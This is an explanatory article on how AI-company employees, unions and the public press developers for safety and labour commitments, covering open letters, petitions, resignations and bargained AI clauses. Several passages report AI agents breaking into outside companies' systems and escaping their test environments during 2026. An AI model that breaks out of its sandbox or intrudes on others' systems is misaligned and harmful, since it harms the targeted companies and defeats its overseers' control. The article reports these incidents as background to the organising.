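# Collective action by workers and the public to win safety commitments from AI developers

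## Who presses AI developers, and what do they ask for?

Employees, trade unions and members of the public have tried for most of a decade to make AI developers accept limits on their work. Most of this effort targets frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is collective action, in which people act together for an aim that none of them could secure alone. A company can ignore one researcher who dislikes a contract more easily than several hundred who sign the same letter.

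Workers and the public ask for two kinds of commitment. A safety commitment is a developer's promise to limit, test, disclose or delay something about its AI systems or their use. A labour commitment is an employer's promise about pay, jobs, monitoring or the use of AI at work, and the employer may be a hospital or a city that has never trained an AI model. A safer AI system benefits even people who did nothing to achieve it, so each person has a reason to leave the effort to others, which economists call free-riding.

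A trade union is a standing organisation of workers that deals with employers on its members' behalf. Workers can join one without asking the company. An employer recognises a union when it accepts, voluntarily or by legal order, that the union bargains for a defined group of its staff. The union and employer then negotiate terms for the whole group and write them into an agreement, a process called collective bargaining. British staff of the video-game maker Rockstar Games voted against recognition in November 2026, by 75.3% to 24.7%. According to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026), recognition would have brought bargaining over pay, overtime, bonuses, leave and pensions, but only consultation over AI and layoffs. Consultation is a weaker right because the employer can still do as it likes. The union continues without recognition, and much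 of the organising at AI developers also takes place without it.

### The four groups

Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who train the models and build products on them. Their most formal effort to organize is at Google DeepMind in London. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a vote on a union was still to come on 1 December 2026. *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* (Andrias) puts union membership in American professional and technical services at only 1.3%, compared with 6% for the private sector as a whole.

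Contract and data workers label images, rate a model's answers and moderate content, often for an outsourcing firm. Their newest organisation, Data Workers United, drew more than a hundred people to an online launch in late November 2026, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, an article in the German outlet Netzpolitik. It brings together workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany, a research collective called the Distributed AI Research Institute, and a Berlin campaign group called Superrr. It is modelled partly on Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which Koebler (2026) describes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. People at the launch asked how to organise where no community exists yet, since secrecy clauses often forbid data workers to talk about their jobs. Another difficulty is that American law obliges an employer to bargain only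 with its own employees, as Andrias points out. A developer therefore need not bargain with a contractor's labellers, even though they help to train its model.

Unions in other industries represent workers whose employers buy AI. In September 2026, Californian union leaders urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign nine bills on AI at work, including a rule that only a human may fire or discipline a worker (CBS News, *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*). Unions disagree about data centres. Those representing nurses, professors and flight attendants back a federal bill that would halt data centre construction until Congress sets safeguards, while building trades unions oppose any such halt because their members build the centres (Truthout, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*).

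The last group is the public, as voters, customers and neighbours of data centres, together with the campaign groups that claim to speak for it. One such group is the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (an American committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, raised without limit, if it does not coordinate with candidates). It describes itself as a body of workers, organisers, policy experts and "everyday people", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Campaign groups and unions also sign each other's letters. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about extreme risks from AI, signed a letter on workers' rights that a think tank and the technology arm of the main American union federation had helped to lead (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026).

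### The four kinds of demand

Some demands would limit the use of AI, above all in weapons and surveillance. More than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive in April 2026 to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. The DeepMind organisers want individual staff to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. The company could still take on those projects if it found other people willing to do the work. Outside the companies, Access Now, a digital-rights group, has published a joint statement against the use of language models to generate and rank military targets.

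Other demands concern how fast a developer moves, how it tests, and whom it lets in to check. A thousand workers had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026, according to Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. The petition is an unusual way to press employers, because its signers ask the US government for the means to control the pace, and they include company leaders. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists OpenAI's chief scientist among them and quotes Anthropic's statement that its chief executive had signed. A narrower demand is for outside evaluators, independent researchers who examine a developer's models and practices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog essay from November 2026, proposes that staff insist on evaluators with the same access as employees by a fixed date. A fixed date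 makes it possible to tell whether the company has missed it.

Freedom to warn the public is an older request. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June 2024 calling for more transparency and a culture open to criticism, as The Spokesman-Review reported. The obstacle is often a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, published a contract with such a clause that lasts for life. Some of the other demands depend on this one, because people outside a developer have few ways to learn that it has broken a promise about testing or weapons unless someone inside can tell them.

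Some demands concern jobs and pay. More than 600 people laid off by Oracle are asking for better severance and longer healthcare, and they say the company used them to train AI systems before dismissing them (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). American data workers' complaints include low wages, unpaid training time and missing benefits, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union CWA. The urgency of the threat to jobs is debatable. Michael Bernick, a former head of California's employment department, told CBS News that recent figures showed no significant effect on jobs in the state.

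Some safety demands are also demands about working conditions. The number of people who test a model before its release, and the weeks they get for it, affect the testers' workload, much as the number of patients per nurse does on a ward. They also determine how much testing the model receives. An Astral Codex Ten essay lists safety-team staffing, whistleblower protection and audits as safety issues that are also workplace issues, along with the automation of AI research, which would put the researchers out of work. This overlap matters in the United States because the law gives strikers more protection against dismissal when they strike over working conditions. The essay concedes that the end of the world would probably not count as a deterioration in working conditions, since it would damage everything else just as much.

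Campaigners sometimes make both kinds of demand in a single text. In an open letter from late 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice demanded renewable power for data centres and working groups of non-managers with a say over how the company uses AI and over any resulting layoffs. The two kinds of demand can also conflict. A halt to data centres would restrict the computing power that developers depend on, but the electricians' union fights it as a threat to jobs.

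### Where the leverage comes from

These demands have force only when the group making them has leverage, which is the harm it can do to a company, or the benefit it can withhold, if the company refuses.

Technical staff get most of their leverage from having scarce skills. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for researchers in 2025 drove the pay of the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. This leverage has limits. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The leverage may also be short-lived. Lovely observes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that the researchers are working to make themselves obsolete,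 and that if they succeed, they will lose their bargaining power before everyone else does.

Striking is a traditional tactic for workers whom an employer could replace one at a time but not all at once. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*, from the Greek outlet newmoney, reports that city workers in Oakland, California, voted 94.1% in favour of authorising a strike on 22 October 2026, with protection against AI among their demands, and reached an agreement before the planned walkout date. Workers at AI developers have so far only talked about striking. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini and Claude need constant maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike, but also that the DeepMind staff were not close to calling one.

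Bad publicity damages a company's reputation with politicians, customers and its own employees. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that much of its effect comes through employees, because companies fear that staff will conclude they are on the wrong side and leave. If he is right, bad press works partly by threatening companies with the loss of scarce researchers, and it should have less effect on a company whose employees have nowhere else to go.

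Subscribers, businesses and governments can press AI developers by taking their money elsewhere, but they do not always press for more safety. The US government, perhaps the customer with the most money to withhold, pushed Anthropic for fewer limits. When the company refused a Pentagon contract that lacked guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk.

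Votes matter because developers need friendly lawmakers, and both sides spend money on elections. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-industry political group after some researchers publicly criticised the group. She also notes that executives were already adapting to a public backlash, so the researchers don't deserve all the credit.

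Finally, the law can force a company to do what it would not do voluntarily. New British rules on union access to workplaces took effect on 30 October 2026, and within weeks Google had agreed to let the union Prospect speak to its UK staff, in person and online. A Google spokesperson said the company did so to comply with the legislation, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*.

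### What a concession can look like

A company that gives in to pressure can make concessions that are much easier to withdraw in some cases than in others. They appear below roughly in order, from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

1. A spoken promise or public statement. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Within a month the three researchers it had dismissed were voicing fears that it would back out, which OpenAI denied, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. A statement of this kind costs only embarrassment to abandon.
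2. A published policy. Outsiders can quote it and compare versions, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Google's AI policy ruled out applications "likely to cause harm" until early 2025, when the company dropped the passage.
3. A private contract. Here the other party can sue, provided that it still wants to. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 it accepted clauses that barred military use of DeepMind's technology and promised an independent ethics board for any artificial general intelligence. By Lovely's account the board met once.
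4. A collective agreement. A union has a continuing interest in watching over it, and the employer cannot simply reissue it like a policy. It does expire: Oakland's runs for three years. It also needs policing. The unions at Yale University have a clause on technological change, and they claim that the university brought in an AI tool without the 90 days' notice they were due, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026).
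5. A statute. It binds every developer within its reach, including those that never agreed to anything, and only a legislature or a court can remove it. A higher legislature is enough, though. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately, that would have cancelled most of the main AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. After an outcry Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

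The order concerns durability alone. A strict policy that a company keeps may achieve more than a feeble law.

### Why 2026

Organising grew in 2026 because three grievances arrived close together. The first was the military use of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* notes that the Pentagon announced an "AI-First" strategy in January. By early May, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and several others had agreed to let it use their AI in classified work for "any lawful use", over the written objections of their own employees. The second was layoffs. Bansal counts close to 400,000 lost technology jobs between the start of 2025 and June 2026, more than 150,000 of them in 2026, while many of the same companies reported higher profits. Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher who studies organising in the industry, told her that technology workers now feel far more precarious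 than they did five or ten years ago; the protests of 2014 to 2019 had mostly concerned outside issues such as government contracts, and those of the next three years had mostly concerned working conditions. The third came over the summer, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside companies' computers. The worst case was the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the software company Hugging Face in July, but Google, Meta and Anthropic also reported agents that had escaped their test environments. The break-ins gave people demanding limits on development an example of harm that had already happened, which they had mostly lacked. They also helped prompt an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, to resign, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his public warnings.

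## What have employees won by letters and threats to leave?

Most organising inside AI developers starts with a letter. Employees can write one with little effort and without a union or the company's permission, and it shows management how many people share a complaint. Employees can also threaten to leave, which is riskier for them but worries management more. Staff at the large developers have used both methods since 2018. One campaign brought back a dismissed chief executive within five days, and others got no answer.

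### How an employee letter works

Organisers first need a demand that people with different views can all sign. "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter by Google and OpenAI staff from late February 2026, shows how narrow such a demand can be. The Pentagon was then pressing both companies to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the letter asked the companies' leaders to "continue to refuse" permission to use their models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for killing without human oversight. Engineers who support most military work could sign that alongside engineers who oppose all of it. The word "continue" also made the letter easier to sign, since the companies only had to keep a position they supposedly already held.

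Worker groups from Amazon, Google and Microsoft published a much broader text about the same dispute that week. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) asks the companies to reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with immigration and border agencies, and accuses them of complicity in war crimes. Seven organisations signed it. Such a text suits groups whose members already agree, but an employee who objected only to the Pentagon's terms would have had to endorse the other demands and the accusation too.

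The next step is to verify the signers, because a company can dismiss a list that anyone could have padded. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reports that people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" had to prove that they held a Google or OpenAI email address. Verification leaves somebody holding evidence that ties each person to a signature, so signers have to trust the organisers. These organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

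Each signer also decides whether to appear by name. Names carry more weight because readers can see how senior the signers are, but the company can also see whom to punish. "We Will Not Be Divided" let people stay anonymous in public after the organisers had checked them, which helps anyone whose contract forbids criticism of the company. In an early copy of the list for the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, roughly a quarter of the signers were anonymous. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice compromised in their letter of late 2025 by printing job titles instead of names, including those of principal engineers and warehouse associates.

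Organisers usually publish early and let the list grow. Axios counted just over 200 signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" on the evening of 26 February. By 4 March there were 857 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, according to ZDNet Korea's *앤트로픽 퇴출 역풍...구글·오픈AI, 군사적 활용 반대 한 목소리*. A growing list shows hesitant colleagues that others have gone first. This list was also part of the letter's argument, because it showed publicly where many employees of both companies stood. The letter claimed that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, and added: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

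Many letters fail at the last step, following up. Workers laid off by Oracle in 2026 wrote a joint letter asking for better severance, and the company replied that it would accept only individual letters. They sent those too, and nothing happened. One organiser told Bansal that requests went into a ticketing portal and came back with unexplained answers from an anonymous HR employee. The workers no longer had any work to withhold, and they could not find out who had the power to grant their requests.

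### Project Maven and the OpenAI revolt

Project Maven was a Pentagon contract under which Google supplied software to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of employees protested. Press reports at the time put the number of signatures at around 4,000, or close to 5% of the workforce, and said that about a dozen people had resigned. The letter asked Google to cancel the project and to adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. Google let the contract expire and published a set of principles for its use of AI, as Clubic recounts. Staff thus got most of what they asked for, although Google served out the contract and its principles still allowed military work other than weapons. (It abandoned the weapons ban in 2025.)

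The protest probably deserves much of the credit, but Google could also give way without losing much. The contract brought in little money compared with the rest of its business, though executives hoped it would lead to bigger ones, and the government did not punish the company for leaving. Academics outside Google had also petitioned against the project. Emily Mazo, the Columbia researcher, told Bansal that most technology workers who protested over social issues in those years faced retaliation or silence, which makes Maven an exception.

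The strongest threat to leave came from OpenAI's staff, over the dismissal of their chief executive rather than over safety commitments. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, by press counts at the time, had signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. The board agreed to Altman's return on 21 November, and most of the directors left.

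Microsoft and other investors, as well as staff, wanted Altman back, and employees had money at stake because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. This makes the revolt a weaker model for safety campaigns. The signers were protecting their own wealth as well as their chief executive, and another employer was ready to hire them, whereas employees who demand that a developer slow down or refuse a contract may have to give up money. The revolt also removed directors whose job included overseeing Altman. It shows that a developer cannot withstand the departure of nearly all its staff, but not whether that many would ever threaten to leave over safety.

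### The Pentagon letters of 2026

Far fewer people signed "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Axios, Alphabet, Google's parent company, has nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI has fewer than 10,000, so the signers as of early March made up about 0.4% of Alphabet's staff and a little over 1% of OpenAI's. Most of Alphabet's staff have nothing to do with training models, so the share among those who do must have been higher.

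OpenAI later signed a contract with the Pentagon, with limits. When the letter had only about 225 signers, Altman was already telling employees he wanted a contract with the same restrictions Anthropic was defending, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*. After the signing, critics objected that the military could use OpenAI's models to watch civilians, and the company added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance to its policy, according to 김 (2026), *우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*.

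That ban matches one of the letter's two demands, but OpenAI was also losing users. ZDNet Korea, citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that the rate at which people deleted the ChatGPT app jumped 295% within a day of the news about the contract. Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in the American App Store on 28 February. A hundred OpenAI employees signed the letter the same week, and no public evidence separates its effect from that of the lost users. Clubic also reports doubts about whether the limits would hold if surveillance law changed.

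Google took longer to decide, and some of its staff used the time to lobby senior people. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that more than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to ask for the same two limits. Dean had voiced support for Anthropic's position and signed a court brief supporting the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside. He had lunch with Dean and, when nobody was responding, messaged the chief executive directly. He writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in.

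In April, with a deal reportedly close, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* counted more than 560 signers, including more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. The total later passed 600, about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff. The letter asked Google to refuse all classified work, a broader demand than the one in February, because surveillance or autonomous killing could take place on classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet, without employees' knowledge. A ban on particular uses means little if nobody at Google can check it. The broader demand may have put off colleagues who would have accepted classified work with safeguards.

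Google signed the deal, quietly by Turner's account, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, then insisted that the company's AI principles had not changed.

Several differences may explain the contrast with Maven. Far fewer employees signed, from a workforce more than twice as large. Refusal had also become riskier for the company. In 2018 Google risked one contract, but by April 2026 the government had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing. According to the worker groups' February statement, the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government compel companies to supply it. Finally, a refusal by Google would not have left the Pentagon without AI, because xAI had accepted a classified contract before the end of February and OpenAI had followed.

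The departures that might have worried Google came too late to affect its decision. Turner left after the company had signed. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that Sofia Liguori resigned in October over military contracts already in force rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Resignations like these can make managers more reluctant to sign the next contract if they believe more will follow.

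### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest safety petition so far, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI systems take over the work of AI research. It makes no demands of the companies. An early copy of the page lists 1,171 signers, and Zvi gives 1,224 a day after publication. He also quotes Andrew Trask's calculation, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the signers included 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, but the ranking is probably right.

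Zvi attributes the long list of signatories to the drafting. The text separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, uses "pacing" where earlier letters used "pause", and does not spell out the worst dangers. Dean Ball of OpenAI could therefore sign alongside his colleague Micah Carroll. Ball says he does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, while Carroll thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

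This breadth makes the result harder to interpret. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the petition was "softpedaling". He argued that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of models that hack other companies while signers think of machines that replace humanity. Zvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it as necessary to get so many names. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). So the list doesn't show that 1,200 employees wanted their companies to slow down that summer.

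Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The endorsements were hardly a concession. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, weeks before the petition, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the text himself. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it needed to show that it took the matter seriously.

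The petition did make the concern visible across companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his comment that it would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He also wanted developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before government got involved. That was closer to a demand on employers than anything in the petition's text.

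### September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, writing that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report based on interviews with a dozen employees and reprinted in The Irish Times, staff had been saying the same things to one another in private. "Jacob took the group chat public," one colleague at Anthropic wrote. After his announcement, AI workers at several companies urged top executives to pause development to allow more time for safety work.

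Other employees began to speak under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all".

That same week Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to decelerate alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, which contained the sentence "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Anthropic undertook to admit outside evaluators, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. (Whether the companies kept these pledges is a separate matter.)

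The best evidence that staff pressure produced the pledges is that they came four days after the resignation, with direct appeals to executives in between. But Amodei may well have started his 3,800-word essay before Coxon posted anything, and nobody outside Anthropic has shown when he began.

The executives had also said similar things before. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and Amodei had called for regulation in a newspaper column the year before his essay. The July break-in moved Altman further. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development. Politicians and investors were also watching the two companies, which both planned to sell shares to the public within a year. Senators on the left and right, including Bernie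 Sanders and Josh Hawley, were calling for investigations.

The pledges also suggest that executives decided what to offer and that employees mainly influenced when they offered it. Employees had asked for a pause, but the companies promised outside evaluators instead. Each company could make that promise on its own, without falling behind rivals or risking the antitrust trouble that executives feared from an agreement to slow down together.

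A comparison between companies gives weak evidence that staff influenced the evaluator pledges. Trask calculated a share of July signers for three companies, and the two with the highest shares, Anthropic and OpenAI, made the pledges in September. But a company whose leaders worry about AI also attracts employees who worry about it, so the pledges and the signatures may have a common cause.

The July break-in was also one reason staff applied pressure. Nine people told the Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do, and Coxon said that such incidents had heightened his fears until "eventually it kind of snapped". On the available evidence, staff probably hastened a promise that their executives were already inclined to make, and made it more embarrassing to abandon.

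### Petitions about jobs and monitoring

Petitions about working conditions are a useful comparison because the same companies receive them alongside petitions about AI safety. An open letter from Amazon employees in late 2025 combined both kinds of demand. It called for clean energy, a say for employees over the use of AI, and a ban on Amazon supplying AI for "violence, surveillance, or mass deportation". The letter had more than 1,000 employee signatures when Paoli (2025) published *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*. Its own page later listed 1,235 employees, including some drivers who work for delivery subcontractors, and 4,034 outside supporters. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed, and the company has made no publicly known concession.

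Meta employees protested against the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that records how they use their computers, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train AI models. Workers put up flyers in at least five American offices on 12 May 2026, and Bansal reports that more than 1,600 people, roughly 2% of the staff, signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta said that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, but the recording continues. Bansal thinks the protest seems to have had some effect. The petition was only one sign of discontent, as morale was already very low after Meta cut about a tenth of its workforce in May, and staff in London had begun to join a union.

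The petition with the most signatures concerned layoffs. More than 4,500 Google employees signed it in July 2026, according to the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, citing the Guardian. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organised it, wanted guaranteed severance pay, the chance to leave voluntarily before any forced cuts, and an end to performance ratings that employees believe follow quotas. The union's president, Parul Koul, argued that Google was posting record results and did not need to dismiss anyone. No concession had been reported when the petition appeared.

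This petition drew more than seven times as many signers as the April letter at the same company. A standing union collected the names. Layoffs threaten the signers personally and few employees favour them, while military work divides the staff and its victims are mostly strangers. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that once the union had an understanding with the company about jobs, "then we can start making more powerful demands". Starting with jobs makes sense, since people who fear dismissal are unlikely to risk their jobs over a weapons contract.

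Across these cases, the number of signatures predicts the outcome poorly. Google gave way to about 4,000 signers in 2018 but is not known to have conceded anything to 4,500 in 2026. How much the company would have to give up is a better predictor. Companies have granted a half-hour pause in monitoring, a sentence about surveillance and access for evaluators, none of which affected their main business. OpenAI's board made a major concession in 2023 because it would have lost the company if it had refused.

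| Case | Demand | Signers (share of staff) | Leverage | Company's answer | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Cancel a drone-footage contract; never build warfare technology | About 4,000 (near 5%) | Bad publicity, some resignations | Let the contract expire; published AI principles | Small contract; academics' protests; no government penalty |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman; board to step down | More than 700 of about 770 (over 90%) | Mass exit to Microsoft | Altman returned; most directors left | Investors' pressure; employees' share sale |
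| "We Will Not Be Divided", February–March 2026 | Keep refusing domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | 857 at Google (0.4%), 100 at OpenAI (just over 1%) | Publicity, scarce skills | OpenAI signed with limits, then wrote in a surveillance ban; Google later signed | Lost ChatGPT users; Altman's stated position |
| Google letter, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | More than 600 (0.3%) | Senior signers, scarce skills | Signed the deal | Fear of government penalties; rivals' contracts |
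| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools to pace AI development | About 1,200 (Anthropic 9.8%, OpenAI 3.3%, Google and DeepMind 1.9%) | Little needed against employers | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Executives signed or shaped it; July break-in |
| Staff appeals, September 2026 | Pause development for safety work | No count | Scarce skills, Coxon's publicity | Pledges to admit outside evaluators | July break-in; executives' own views; Congress; share offerings |
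| Amazon letter, 2025 | Clean energy, a say over AI, no AI for violence or deportation | 1,235 (under 0.1%) | Publicity | No known concession | None to explain |
| Meta petition, 2026 | End the recording of computer use | More than 1,600 (about 2%) | Low morale, union drive | Pauses of up to 30 minutes | Discontent over layoffs |
| Google layoffs petition, 2026 | Severance, voluntary exits, no rating quotas | More than 4,500 (over 2%) | Union backing | No known concession | None to explain |

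### Resign, or stay and organise?

Coxon's departure also revived an argument among worried employees about whether to follow him. Two days after his post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. In a description quoted by The Irish Times, the group says it began as a "skunk works" (small, unofficial) project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety ...". Mishkin addressed people who were wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Astral Codex Ten reports that the coalition already supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise. Neither account gives the number of members, so the coalition's influence is hard to judge.

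One argument for resigning is that it draws attention to employees' fears. Coxon's colleagues had voiced the same fears as he did in group chats for some time, but these reached the public and members of Congress only when he resigned. Someone who gives up a job at Anthropic is also hard to accuse of exaggerating to promote the company's products. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". There is also a moral argument that does not depend on publicity, which is that a person who leaves stops helping to build something they consider dangerous.

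The case against resigning is that a person can do it only once. Afterwards they can no longer see what the company is doing or refuse to do the work, and the company may replace them with somebody who worries less. If the most concerned people leave first, those who remain will find it harder to form a majority on any issue. Astral Codex Ten argues that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave together, whether or not the law required it to. An organised group could also help executives who mean their promises, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise that employees were ready to enforce.

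Staying, however, also has a poor record. Turner tried to persuade the most senior people he could reach, and Google signed anyway. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, which showed that those who stay may not get to choose when they leave. Work on more capable models also continues while employees organise.

Much of the disagreement is about whether employees can coordinate. A lone researcher who stays has little influence and may do more good by quitting publicly, but several hundred can threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They won their demand, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. Astral Codex Ten suggests that even an individual who has decided to quit might first threaten to, and say what would change their mind. No comparable mass threat over a safety demand has become public. The essay warns that researchers' leverage could start to decline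 as early as 2027.

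## What have unions won on AI by contract?

Unlike a letter from employees, a collective agreement binds the company, which may have to defend itself before an arbitrator and pay damages if it ignores a clause. American film, television and video game unions have bargained some of the most detailed clauses on AI, mostly with studios and game companies that use AI but do not develop frontier models. Amazon owns a film studio and trains large models, but the studio's union contracts cover scripts and performances, not the work of Amazon's AI researchers.

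### How a bargained AI clause works

The contract that video game companies signed in 2025 with SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors and voice performers, starts by defining the uses it covers. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) describes a digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. The game contract leaves out older tools such as noise reduction, pitch adjustment and animation software, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a reading of the full text by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. A company owes nothing for a use that falls outside the definition. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, so the actors' 2026 film and television contract states that such a replica counts too.

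The company must then describe in writing how it will use the replica, including whether the replica will talk to players live, as a chatbot would. The performer has to consent by signing a separate document or rider. For most uses, the company cannot ask for consent to future games when it first hires someone, because people who need a job find it hard to refuse the terms.

Performers earn money for each line of dialogue their voice replica speaks, with a line counted as roughly ten words. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, which performers would otherwise have no practical way to check.

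If the union thinks a company has broken the contract, it files a formal complaint called a grievance. If the two sides cannot settle it, the case goes to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both have agreed to accept. The arbitrator can order the company to pay, and courts seldom overturn the result. Because the union brings the claim, a performer does not have to sue a company that might hire them again.

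This protection can lapse with the contract. During the 2023 vote on a new film and television deal, SAG-AFTRA told members that it could not arbitrate claims that had arisen since the old contract ended unless the producers separately agreed.

### Three strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike against the film and television studios on 2 May 2023. It had asked them to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts and that nobody would train AI on its members' work. The studios had offered annual meetings about technology. Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* dates the end of the strike to 24 September, when the two sides reached a tentative deal, but DLA Piper (2023) says writers could not return to work until the 27th. The strike lasted 148 days if counted to the later date.

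The writers won a rule that text produced by AI does not count as a writer's work. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio cannot give someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the rewrite fee, because the contract treats that person as the first writer. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers, and they cannot require writers to use AI. The Guild did not win the ban it wanted on training AI on scripts, but it reserved the right to argue that such training is illegal and left the question to the courts. It asked for raises of 6%, 5% and 5% over three years and settled for 5%, 4% and 3.5%.

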